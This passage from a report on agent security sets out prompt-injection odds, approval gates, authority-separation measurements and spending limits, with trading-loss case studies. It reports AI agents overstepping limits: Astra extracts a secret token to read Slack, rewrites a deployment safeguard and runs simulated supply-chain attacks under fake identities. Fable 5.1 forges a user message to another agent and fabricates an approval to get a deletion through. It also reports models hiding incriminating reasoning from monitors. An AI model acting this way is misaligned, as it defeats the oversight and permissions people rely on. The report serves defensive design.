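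A model's own refusal rate understates what legitimate users lose, because developers also put classifiers around the model. Roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on Gray Swan's benchmark went to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those for earlier models. They also interfered with legitimate users' work, and OpenAI let those users retry on a less capable model.

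### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The agent stays safe through k attempts only if all of them fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1%, the success rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker who makes 15 attempts has a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that reads 1,000 hostile documents has a 63% chance of obeying at least one. With 100,000 hostile documents, it is practically certain to obey at least one, and the expected number is 100. The next table shows how much difference better training would make.

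| Success rate per document | At least one success in 1,000 | At least one success in 100,000 | Expected successes in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 99.995% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 63% | 1 |

To keep the chance of any attack succeeding below 1% over 100,000 hostile documents, the model could obey no more than about one in ten million. Confirming that rate would take about 30 million trials without a failure, because when n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered without failing are compatible with a failure rate of 0.1%.

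The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Gray Swan's results suggest that this is only roughly true. Claude Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.6% for one attempt implies 8.6% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 6.5%. For Opus 5, the formula gives 5.8%, and the measured rate was 4.8%. Attacks probably succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so extra attempts often succeed where an earlier one already had.

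Copies of the same document are even less independent. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If it deceives one agent, it will probably deceive many others that run the same model. The expected number of successes is still the number of attempts multiplied by p, but the successes come in clusters, so most emails would achieve nothing and a few would each compromise many agents.

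A company should not expect to see the benchmark rate in use. Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked, and most hostile emails are probably less skilful. However, a real attacker can tailor an attack to the model the company uses.

OpenAI's results suggest that the success rate depends on where the attacks come from. In its own test, which uses the GPT-Red approach that also helped train the model, 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against Astra. By the formula, that is about 3% over 15 attempts, yet attacks from Gray Swan's competitions succeeded 8.5% of the time. Differences between the scenarios could explain part of the gap. To estimate its own losses, a company would also need to know how many of the documents its agent reads are hostile, which few companies know.

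### Overreach without a request to refuse

Refusal training does not address overreach, because there is no harmful request to refuse. In the invoice example, the agent that split a bill to get under the payment cap was carrying out a legitimate request.

Developers can train models to stay within their authority, as OpenAI did for Astra. But this requires more of a model than refusal does, because the model has to work out at each step what the user would allow.

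In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, including by taking actions they had not asked for, although the rates were low. In a test of whether agents avoid overwriting a user's data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88.

For Astra, OpenAI simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. The table shows how often the models caused harm if they were not told when to ask for confirmation.

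| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Training evidently reduced overreach greatly between the two models. Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the cases that tested for them, and in 4.3% when OpenAI added an instruction to seek approval. OpenAI designed these cases to produce mistakes, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

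Another test measured how often agents looked for a way around a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Training against prompt injection may make this problem harder to solve. 鲍 reports that OpenAI's newer models sometimes mistook the barriers in its tests for prompt injections. In real work, an agent that made this mistake would ignore a genuine restriction because it had been trained to distrust the text it reads.

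OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to estimate how often overreach happens in ordinary work, and had another model check the runs for misbehaviour. It flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, about one in 1,600, and in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra extracted the service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that blocked the deployment of unreviewed code.

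The true difference between the models may be smaller than the difference in these counts. The monitor judged each run largely from the reasoning the model wrote while working, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

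The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. In its supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, Astra invented fake identities to persuade the simulated developers to accept its code. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the overall rate.

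OpenAI's card reports a lower rate for one version of AISI's test, in which the instructions did not mention internet access. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. Stating the boundary therefore prevented nearly all of the violations, but this only works for boundaries that someone has thought of. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on a real network could differ.

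When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 for real work, it found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, always to finish a task it had been given. In one case, a second agent refused to post a code review because the user had not ordered it directly. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with a message written as if it came from the user, but Anthropic's tool-call classifier blocked the attempt. In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 got past the check by quoting an approval the user had never written.

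## How is an approval check built so that a manipulated agent cannot skip it?

An approval check can stop a deceived or overreaching agent only if the agent cannot produce the evidence of approval itself. In one case, Fable 5.1 quoted an approval that no user had written, and the check allowed a deletion because it accepted the model's own text as evidence. Jing, an independent researcher, built a check that requires evidence the agent cannot produce, then attacked it with a large set of test cases.

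### Four roles

Jing's design divides the work among four parts. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate compares the draft with a file of 17 rules and returns a verdict of allow, ask or deny. An executor, which holds the privileges the action needs, carries it out after confirming that the gate has cleared it. An auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, but cannot approve or block actions.

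An "allow" verdict lets the action run immediately. A "deny" verdict stops it unless somebody explicitly overrides the rules. With "ask", the gate holds the action until a person approves it. If nobody answers within a fixed time, the gate rejects the action, so an agent cannot get it through by asking when nobody is available. The log does not attribute an expired request to anyone, because no person made the decision.

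Jing is designed for an agent that is itself the adversary, or that an attacker controls, and that can write anything. The gate, its rules and the log therefore sit where the agent cannot change them. The gate also contains no language model, so the same action under the same rules always gets the same verdict. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model used here might correctly deny 99% of unauthorised requests, but attackers could exploit the other 1%. Progent and CaMeL, two other systems for controlling agents, also enforce their rules in ordinary software.

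The gate accepts actions either as text commands, like those a programmer enters, or as typed records. Many different commands can perform the same deletion, and a gate that searches the text for forbidden patterns has to recognise all of them. A typed record names an operation from a fixed list, gives the full location of each file and supplies any other details in a set format. The gate can then check each field against its rules without interpreting a command. However, an agent restricted to records can do only what the designer of the record format thought to include.

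### Approving one exact action

Suppose a person approves a script that tidies a folder, and the agent then replaces the script's contents before it runs. If the approval refers only to the script's name or stated purpose, it still looks valid. Jing's first version had this flaw because it checked that the agent's stated intention had not changed but did not check the file. In a live test of seven variations on the swap, two deleted a decoy file that Jing had planted as a target.

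Jing fixed this with a digest, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. In practice, changing even one character produces a different digest. If h is the function that computes it, the gate records h(f) when it approves a file f. Just before running a file g, the executor computes h(g) and proceeds only if

h(g) = h(f)

After the fix, none of the seven variations ran. In the wider set of 31 attacks on approvals, adding the executor's check raised the number blocked from 19 to 28.

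An approval should also work only once, or an agent with permission to pay a bill could pay it repeatedly. One of Jing's early versions left approvals valid after use and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse them. Making each approval single-use raised this to 100%. The executor records the use itself, because if a separate program failed to record it, the approval would stay valid.

Single-use approvals can still lead to a double payment, as Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. In their example, a user confirms one transfer of $500. The software issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. The software issues a new token, and another $500 leaves the account. This happens without an attack, even though each token works only once. Agents frequently repeated the request in the paper's 10,152 test runs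 in which the outcome of an action was uncertain.

Their remedy is to keep a lasting record of the user's confirmation, including a budget b for how many times the action may happen. Let I be the number of permissions the software issues for that confirmation, A the number it admits for execution and E the number of times the action takes effect. The system should guarantee that

E ≤ A ≤ I ≤ b

For an ordinary payment, b is 1. The software can enforce the second and third inequalities by itself, because it looks up the confirmation before issuing a permission and marks the permission as in use before calling the bank. The first inequality also depends on the bank. Every retry carries the same reference number, and the money can move twice if the bank doesn't recognise that number and return the earlier result.

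In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a reviewer can grant a permit for one call with its exact arguments. The permit counts as used even if the tool fails, so the agent cannot retry without a new approval. This adds work for the reviewer, who could approve a second payment without knowing that the first went through.

Approvals can also go out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In five, the approval covered the action at first but stayed in force after something relevant had changed, such as the text of a script or the organisation's policy. In the other 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did.

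A digest does not show whether an approval has been withdrawn. If a manager approves a software release and then withdraws the approval, the software and its digest stay the same. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval at the last moment when the system can still prevent the action from taking effect. At that point, the approval must still be in force, the facts it relied on must still be true, and it must cover exactly what is about to happen.

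A single approval must also meet every condition. Suppose approval A is in force but covers an old version of a customer's record, while approval B covers the current version but has been revoked. If the system checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval covers the current version, both checks will pass and the system will make a change that nobody currently authorises.

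Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would respect a withdrawn approval when their instructions stated the rule but no such check enforced it. GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models almost always complied when they received timely notice of a withdrawal, while Qwen and Gemma models complied less often. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by looking. Better refusal training might make a model look more often, but the approval could still change after it looked.

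In a set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet agents fixed bugs and tried to publish the results after somebody had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only the software's version published all 12 releases. A service that also checked the approval published none, and in 11 of the 12 cases the agent then published to a test site it had separate permission to use. The instructions had named the test site as a fallback, so these results do not show that agents will find a permitted alternative by themselves. Checking the approval added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

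### Dynamic linking in European payments

*Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of an EU regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU, sets out a similar rule for payments, called dynamic linking. When a customer pays somebody online, the bank identifies her by at least two elements, such as a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once and that nobody should be able to forge.

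Dynamic linking ties the authentication code to the payment. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must work only for that amount and payee. If malware on her computer replaces the payee after she has approved the payment, the code no longer works. The bank must also protect the information it displays, because otherwise she could approve a payment of 4,800 pounds while her screen shows 48.

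Dynamic linking protects only the amount and the payee, whereas Jing's digest changes with any alteration to the file. Those are usually the two facts that matter in a payment, and the narrower rule allows a typing error in the payment reference to be corrected without a new approval. A command that deletes files has no such short list of important facts, so binding the approval to the whole command is safer.

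For a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. If software moved 2,000 pounds from one listed supplier to another, neither the total nor the list of payees would change. A company whose agent pays invoices in batches should therefore also bind the approval to each supplier's amount.

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules but intends to keep dynamic linking. In April 2026, the Council of the EU circulated a compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation that would require banks to link authentication for remote payments to a specific amount and payee. The European Banking Authority would have to draft new technical standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force. The Council adopted its position on 29 October, but as of 2 November the European Parliament still had to vote before the regulation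 could become law (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

### The invoice under this design

In the invoice example, a company using Jing's design could have its agent submit a record with five fields: the operation ("pay supplier"), the supplier's number, the account, the amount and the invoice number. The rules might allow payments of up to 500 pounds to accounts on the supplier list, require finance staff to approve larger payments to those accounts, and deny payments to any other account.

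If the hidden text leads the agent to enter the thief's account, the gate denies the payment, as before. The thief might instead have the agent submit the correct account and change it after someone in finance approves the payment. The executor would then refuse to pay, because the altered record's digest would not match that of the approved record. It would also refuse to pay the approved record twice. Writing "already approved by finance" in the request would have no effect, because the executor accepts only an approval that the gate has recorded.

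If the agent writes the summary that the finance employee sees, a deceived agent can describe the payment as routine and leave out the account number. The gate should therefore build her screen from the record and show the account on file beside the one in the request. The digest guarantees only that the payment matches what she approved, so if she approves a false invoice, the company will still pay it.

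### What Jing's test found

Jing wrote 313 test cases and finalised them before evaluating any version of the system. They were 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight versions of the system, from one with no gate to the complete design inside a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on what a program can read or change, whatever command it runs.

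The table shows four of the eight versions. Attack success is the share of 117 disguised operations that the system permitted. Jing left out five other operations because the computer could not have run them anyway.

| Version | Attack success | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design | 30.8% | 0% |
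| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Without a gate, 115 of the 117 attacks succeeded. The simple gate stopped 64 of them, the rest of the design stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 more, leaving nine. The four-part structure therefore added less protection against disguised commands than either the simple gate or the sandbox did. This is unsurprising because part of it exists to prevent altered or reused approvals, which the 117 attacks did not involve. But a company that adopted the design without a sandbox should expect an attack success rate closer to 30.8% than to 7.7%.

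Another version accepted only typed records and permitted four of 18 attacks (22.2%). This rate is lower than the full design's, but most of the attacks could not be expressed as records, and 18 cases are too few for a reliable comparison.

Jing counted every "ask" verdict as permission, as if the agent could approve its own request. A human approver who rejected some of those requests would have lowered these rates.

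The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against a real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those succeeded, a rate of 7.6%. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the simulation had also predicted five successes, but for different attacks from the five that succeeded. Jing also ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and with it off, which gives better evidence of its effect. Of these, 45 succeeded only when the sandbox was off.

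The sandbox also caused all the blocking of legitimate work, which affected six of 54 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%. The gate permitted files in the workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the folder where the agent was working, so it stopped tasks that the gate had approved. Giving both the same boundaries should recover some of these tasks.

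Jing gave three models only an instruction to require approval. For comparison, the next table shows their decisions on 59 of the disguised operations and 30 legitimate tasks.

| Model | Disguised operations permitted | Legitimate tasks not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% |

This comparison is harsh on the models because Jing again counted a request for confirmation as permission, although the instructions required the models to ask. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its responses across all the cases. A person answering those requests would have stopped some of the operations. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how well the models recognise danger. The test also did not measure whether they would have refused to write the commands themselves.

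The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five repetitions for only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. The gate always gives the same verdict for the same case, which makes its mistakes easier to find and correct, but also lets an attacker who finds one exploit it repeatedly.

Jing designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran everything on one Windows computer, so an outsider's attacks or another operating system might give different results. The comparison with the models also used fewer cases than the test of the gate.

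The test revealed four faults that Jing had missed when reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the gate reject two kinds of record every time, which at first looked like caution. Another caused 31.3% of the log's records to disappear when eight processes wrote to it at once, and an auditor reading the log would not have known that any were missing. Jing fixed this by making the processes take turns. When Jing deliberately broke something the gate depended on, the gate failed safely, by refusing to proceed, in only 87.5% of cases.

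### Every route to the outcome

Suppose the company in the invoice example installs the gate but leaves the bank's web password in the agent's browser. The agent can log in to the bank and pay the thief there, without writing a tool call that the gate would check. If the gate denies a payment that the agent has assessed as legitimate, the agent may use the website just to finish the job, without trying to evade the gate.

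To prevent an agent from skipping the check, every request must pass through the reference monitor, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this is difficult for agents, because checking only tool calls can leave gaps. For example, an agent using a web browser sends clicks and keystrokes, and nobody can write a sensible payment rule in terms of clicks. They describe a research system, ceLLMate, that checks the messages the browser sends to a website. These messages show what a click will do, so a rule can refer to that action.

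A company can also restrict access to the thing it wants to protect. For example, it could have the bank accept payments only from the executor's login and never give the agent that login. The company would then not need to predict every way the agent might try to pay, because any attempt without the login would fail. Similarly, the sandbox in Jing's test limited which files a command could change, so it could stop a disguised command that the gate had failed to recognise.

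### How many parties does an outcome need?

An "ask for approval" setting stops an agent from acting alone only if no other route lets it do so. *AuthorityLens* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this. The method starts from an outcome, such as a payment arriving in a client's account, and searches for the smallest group of people or AI agents that can bring it about.

The paper illustrates this with three versions of a bank where a case handler wants to compensate a client. In the first, the handler has no access to payments, so no group can make the payment. In the second, the handler can make the payment alone. In the third, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve one, so the smallest group that can make the payment is the two of them together.

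A group is sufficient for an outcome if its members can achieve it under the system's rules. It is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest such group for outcome x. Chen and colleagues use this to calculate two figures for a system:

- System authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can achieve at all.
- Authority separation is the average of m(x) over the outcomes it can achieve.

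System authority is higher in the second bank than in the first. The third bank has the same system authority as the second, but its authority separation is 2 instead of 1.

Chen and colleagues applied the measure to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, reading stored credentials or deploying software. For each of 13 configurations, they studied the agent's code and ran tests to find out who had to take part in bringing about each outcome. The table shows the main results.

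| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Need one party | Need two | Need three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, either approval mode | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, build or planning mode | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
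| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, planning mode | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |

Full Access makes only two more outcomes possible for Codex. Its main effect is to remove the need for a second party in the 279 outcomes that required one, so the share of the list that the agent can achieve alone rises from 53% to 100%.

OpenCode's planning mode blocks the agent's usual way of editing files but leaves other ways to get the same result, so the agent can achieve the same 537 outcomes without the user as it can in build mode. Planning mode may still help keep an agent focused on planning, but it gives the user no more protection than build mode. By contrast, Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the agent's general ability to run commands, which reduces the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

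Chen and colleagues also found weaknesses in how Codex and OpenCode check individual requests, and reported them privately to the developers in September 2026. The consequences of these weaknesses depended on whether another control limited what the agent could reach. In Codex, a sandbox still protected files outside the workspace, so deleting them still required a second party. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so the agent could act alone.

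### Adding agents without adding checks

Adding an agent can make a system easier or harder to manipulate. Chen and colleagues call it authority replication when the new agent can do the same things independently, and authority separation when the system requires the new agent to take part before anything happens. If five agents can each pay invoices, hidden text needs to deceive only one of them. If one agent proposes payments and another must approve them, the text has to deceive both.

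To tell these effects apart, Chen and colleagues give each party p a score. For an outcome x, let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal group that includes p. The party earns 1/d(p, x) for that outcome, or nothing if no such group includes it. Its score is the average over all the outcomes on the list:

a(p) = (1/599) × Σ 1/d(p, x)

In Codex's approval modes, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with a reviewer, so its score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. Codex can also start helper agents with the same permissions. Each helper scores 0.764 too, and the main agent's score stays the same however many it starts, because none of them needs the others. Adding a required reviewing model does lower the main agent's score, from 0.916 to 0.468 in Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, which almost never asks the user.

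The reviewer may itself be able to take actions. In one of Codex's approval modes, the reviewer is a second model, and Chen and colleagues found that it could achieve 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. Most of these (104) only involved reading information, but some changed the state of the system. Someone assessing this mode would need to consider what a deceived reviewer could do as well as what it might wrongly approve.

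Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss the risk that one agent influences another. Suppose one agent can prepare payments but not approve them, and another can approve but not prepare them. Each looks safe alone, but Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that the first may be able to influence the second, for example by writing something that the second reads. He proposes mapping these connections and treating connected agents as if they might combine their permissions, if the possible damage exceeds a threshold the organisation chooses.

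Parisel's framework is theoretical, and a connection on the map does not mean that one agent could persuade the other. Such connections are also hard to avoid entirely, since an approving agent must at least read the request. However, a company can reduce the influence by showing the approver only the payment record and the supplier list, without the proposing agent's explanation.

The number of parties that *AuthorityLens* reports for each outcome is a maximum, because Chen and colleagues may have missed a route that needs fewer. *AuthorityLens* also gives every outcome equal weight, so reading a minor file counts as much as deploying software to customers. Its measure counts a reviewer who approves everything unread as a full second party. Codex's two approval modes get identical results in the table, although a person reviews requests in one and a language model does in the other.

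## How much harm do limits still allow?

Suppose a thief gains complete control over what the invoice agent writes. The model no longer refuses anything, and it has access to every rule in the policy gate. The company's losses then depend on the limits the gate enforces and how long the theft lasts.

### The most an attacker can take

Let N be the number of agents, C the most each can pay out in a period, and T the number of periods before someone notices and stops the payments. Each agent can pay out at most C × T in that time, so the total loss L satisfies

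L ≤ N × C × T

Suppose the company runs five invoice agents, each with a daily limit of 20,000 pounds, and discovers the theft after seven days. The most it can lose is 5 × 20,000 × 7 = 700,000 pounds. If the five agents instead share a daily limit of 40,000 pounds, the maximum loss falls to 40,000 × 7 = 280,000 pounds. All figures for this company are illustrative.

The bound does not depend on how the model behaves, so it holds whether the agent is deceived, the user is dishonest or the agent overreaches. It does require that no payment can bypass the gate. Refusal training provides no such bound. A model that resists 99.9% of hidden instructions makes theft rarer, but if it obeys one and there is no limit, the thief could empty the account in the first minute.

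The way a daily limit is measured can change how much a thief can take. If the limit resets at midnight, a theft that runs from one Monday afternoon to the next covers eight calendar days, and the thief can take 800,000 pounds. A limit that applies to any 24-hour period keeps the total to about 700,000.

### What each kind of limit adds

A cap on each payment leaves the total unlimited, but it stops a single large mistake, such as an amount with three extra zeros. It also forces a thief to make many payments to steal a large sum, which gives staff more chances to notice.

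A list of approved payees leaves the formula unchanged but restricts who can receive the money. Unless the thief gets his own account onto the list or works with a supplier, he can only make the agent overpay real suppliers or pay them twice. The company can usually recover that money, although some of Revlon's lenders refused to return money that Citibank had sent them by mistake.

A delay before release gives staff time to cancel payments. If the gate holds each payment for D days, and staff discover the theft after T days, they can cancel the payments from the last D days. The bound becomes N × C × (T − D), or zero if they discover the theft within D days. With a two-day delay, the company could lose at most 500,000 pounds under the separate limits and 200,000 under the shared one.

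A two-day delay on payments only helps if somebody checks the payments while they wait. A company that discovers thefts from its bank statement won't see a payment until the money has left, so the delay postpones both the theft and its discovery by two days and saves no money.

The gate must also count pending payments against the limit. Otherwise an agent could schedule hundreds of payments while its recorded spending was still zero. The payments company Dakota handles this by counting a scheduled payment towards the period in which it is due.

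### Worst case and expected loss

The bound gives the worst case for one theft. A company also needs to know what it should expect to lose in an ordinary year, which is

expected loss = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

Suppose the agents read 1,000 hostile invoices a year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs an average of 100,000 pounds before someone stops it. The expected loss is 100,000 pounds a year. The table shows the effect of a model that is ten times harder to deceive, and of the shared limit, assuming the limit reduces the average loss per success to 60,000 pounds.

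| Change | Expected loss per year | Worst case for one theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | £700,000 |
| Better refusal | £10,000 | £700,000 |
| Shared limit | £60,000 | £280,000 |
| Both | £6,000 | £280,000 |

Better refusal reduces the expected loss much more in this example, but it leaves the worst case unchanged. A company with 300,000 pounds in reserve could survive any single theft under the shared limit, whereas under the separate limits one theft could bankrupt it. A tighter limit doesn't always reduce the expected loss, though. If thieves typically take one payment of 4,800 pounds and disappear, neither daily limit affects them.

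The two figures also differ in how much a company has to guess. It chooses its own limits and can test how quickly staff notice a false payment. The number of attacks and their success rate are much harder to estimate.

### Splitting payments and multiplying agents

A common rule requires approval only for payments above a threshold. In the earlier design, the agent could pay up to 500 pounds to a listed supplier without approval. A thief with an account on the list could have each agent make 40 payments of 500 pounds a day. Over seven days, the five agents would make 1,400 payments without approval and lose the full 700,000 pounds.

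The remedy is a separate daily limit on the total of payments that nobody has approved. If that limit is 2,000 pounds per agent, the thief can take at most 5 × 2,000 × 7 = 70,000 pounds without also deceiving an approver.

KPMG's *Your money, their agent*, a consultancy's guide to agents in finance, calls this kind of splitting "micro-structuring". KPMG warns that an agent could also spread small transfers across several payment systems to stay under each system's limits. It gives no figures on how often this happens. An agent may also split payments to meet a deadline, with no attacker involved.

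Limits per agent also fail if an attacker can increase the number of agents. Codex, for example, can start helper agents with the same permissions as the main one. If each helper had its own limit of 20,000 pounds a day, N in the formula would be unbounded. The company should therefore set the limit on the bank account that the money leaves, so that all agents share it.

A similar mistake can occur with payees. A limit of 10,000 pounds a month shared by three suppliers allows 10,000 pounds in total, while the same limit for each supplier allows 30,000. Dakota warns customers in its documentation that confusing the two is the most common way to authorise more than they intended.

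### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

Automated trading firms have dealt with fast, faulty software for longer than companies that use AI agents have. In 2012, Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. It had set a limit low enough to prevent most of the damage, but no software enforced it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the error to an update that a technician failed to copy to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades.

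The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the program that sent the orders. Knight's main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. These positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted almost immediately.

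Staff also made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too. The time T in the bound therefore has to include repairing the fault as well as discovering it, unless staff can switch the system off.

Knight checked orders at earlier stages, but the 212 orders that passed those checks were legitimate, and the error arose afterwards. A company should likewise enforce an agent's payment limit immediately before the bank receives the instruction, because an earlier check might cover only a reasonable request to pay this week's invoices.

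The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have such controls. They must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule.

### Citigroup's missing hard block

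In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the broker a total of almost £62 million.

The trading system had soft blocks and hard blocks, and traders could override only the soft ones. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system showed the trader 711 warnings in one window that displayed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that only 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and that traders could click through the others "with ease".

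The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. But the main one limited each order separately to $2 billion, so it would have allowed up to $698 billion across 349 orders. London had no hard block on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket, even though $4 billion was nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade. A limit on the total can therefore be high enough not to interfere with ordinary work and still prevent a disaster.

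London had a soft block on the total, but the system lacked the market data to calculate it. It displayed a warning that the total could not be found, and the trader could continue. Dakota's software instead refuses a payment when it cannot add up the amounts that count towards a limit.

Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far from its level at the time of the order. Citigroup had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error. An agent's limit can also stay too loose if a manager raises it to pay an unusually large invoice and forgets to lower it. An automatic expiry date on every increase would prevent this.

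Monitoring did not help either. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and another team, covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 alerts about large orders. The trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the orders about 15 minutes after entering them.

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The loss could have been much larger, but other controls suspended most of the orders, and the trading program was spreading the sales over the day. That schedule worked like a delay before release, because it left most of the remaining orders unfilled when the trader cancelled them.

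### Limits inside agent payments

Payment companies have begun to limit agents' authority to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user approves these conditions in advance on a screen that no language model controls. This approval creates an "open" mandate, and the agent later adds a "closed" one for the specific purchase it has found.

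*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, requires the firm that supplies the payment details to first check the purchase against the user's conditions. The check must run in ordinary code, even if the firm uses a language model elsewhere.

The available conditions closely match the limits in the invoice example. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists approved payees, a range for each payment, a total budget, how often the agent may pay and the dates on which it may do so. If the agent has already spent s, a further payment x can go ahead only if

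s + x ≤ B

where B is the budget. Unlike a daily limit, B does not renew, so the most the user can lose under that mandate is B, however long a theft goes unnoticed. The specification also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the one in its example lasts an hour.

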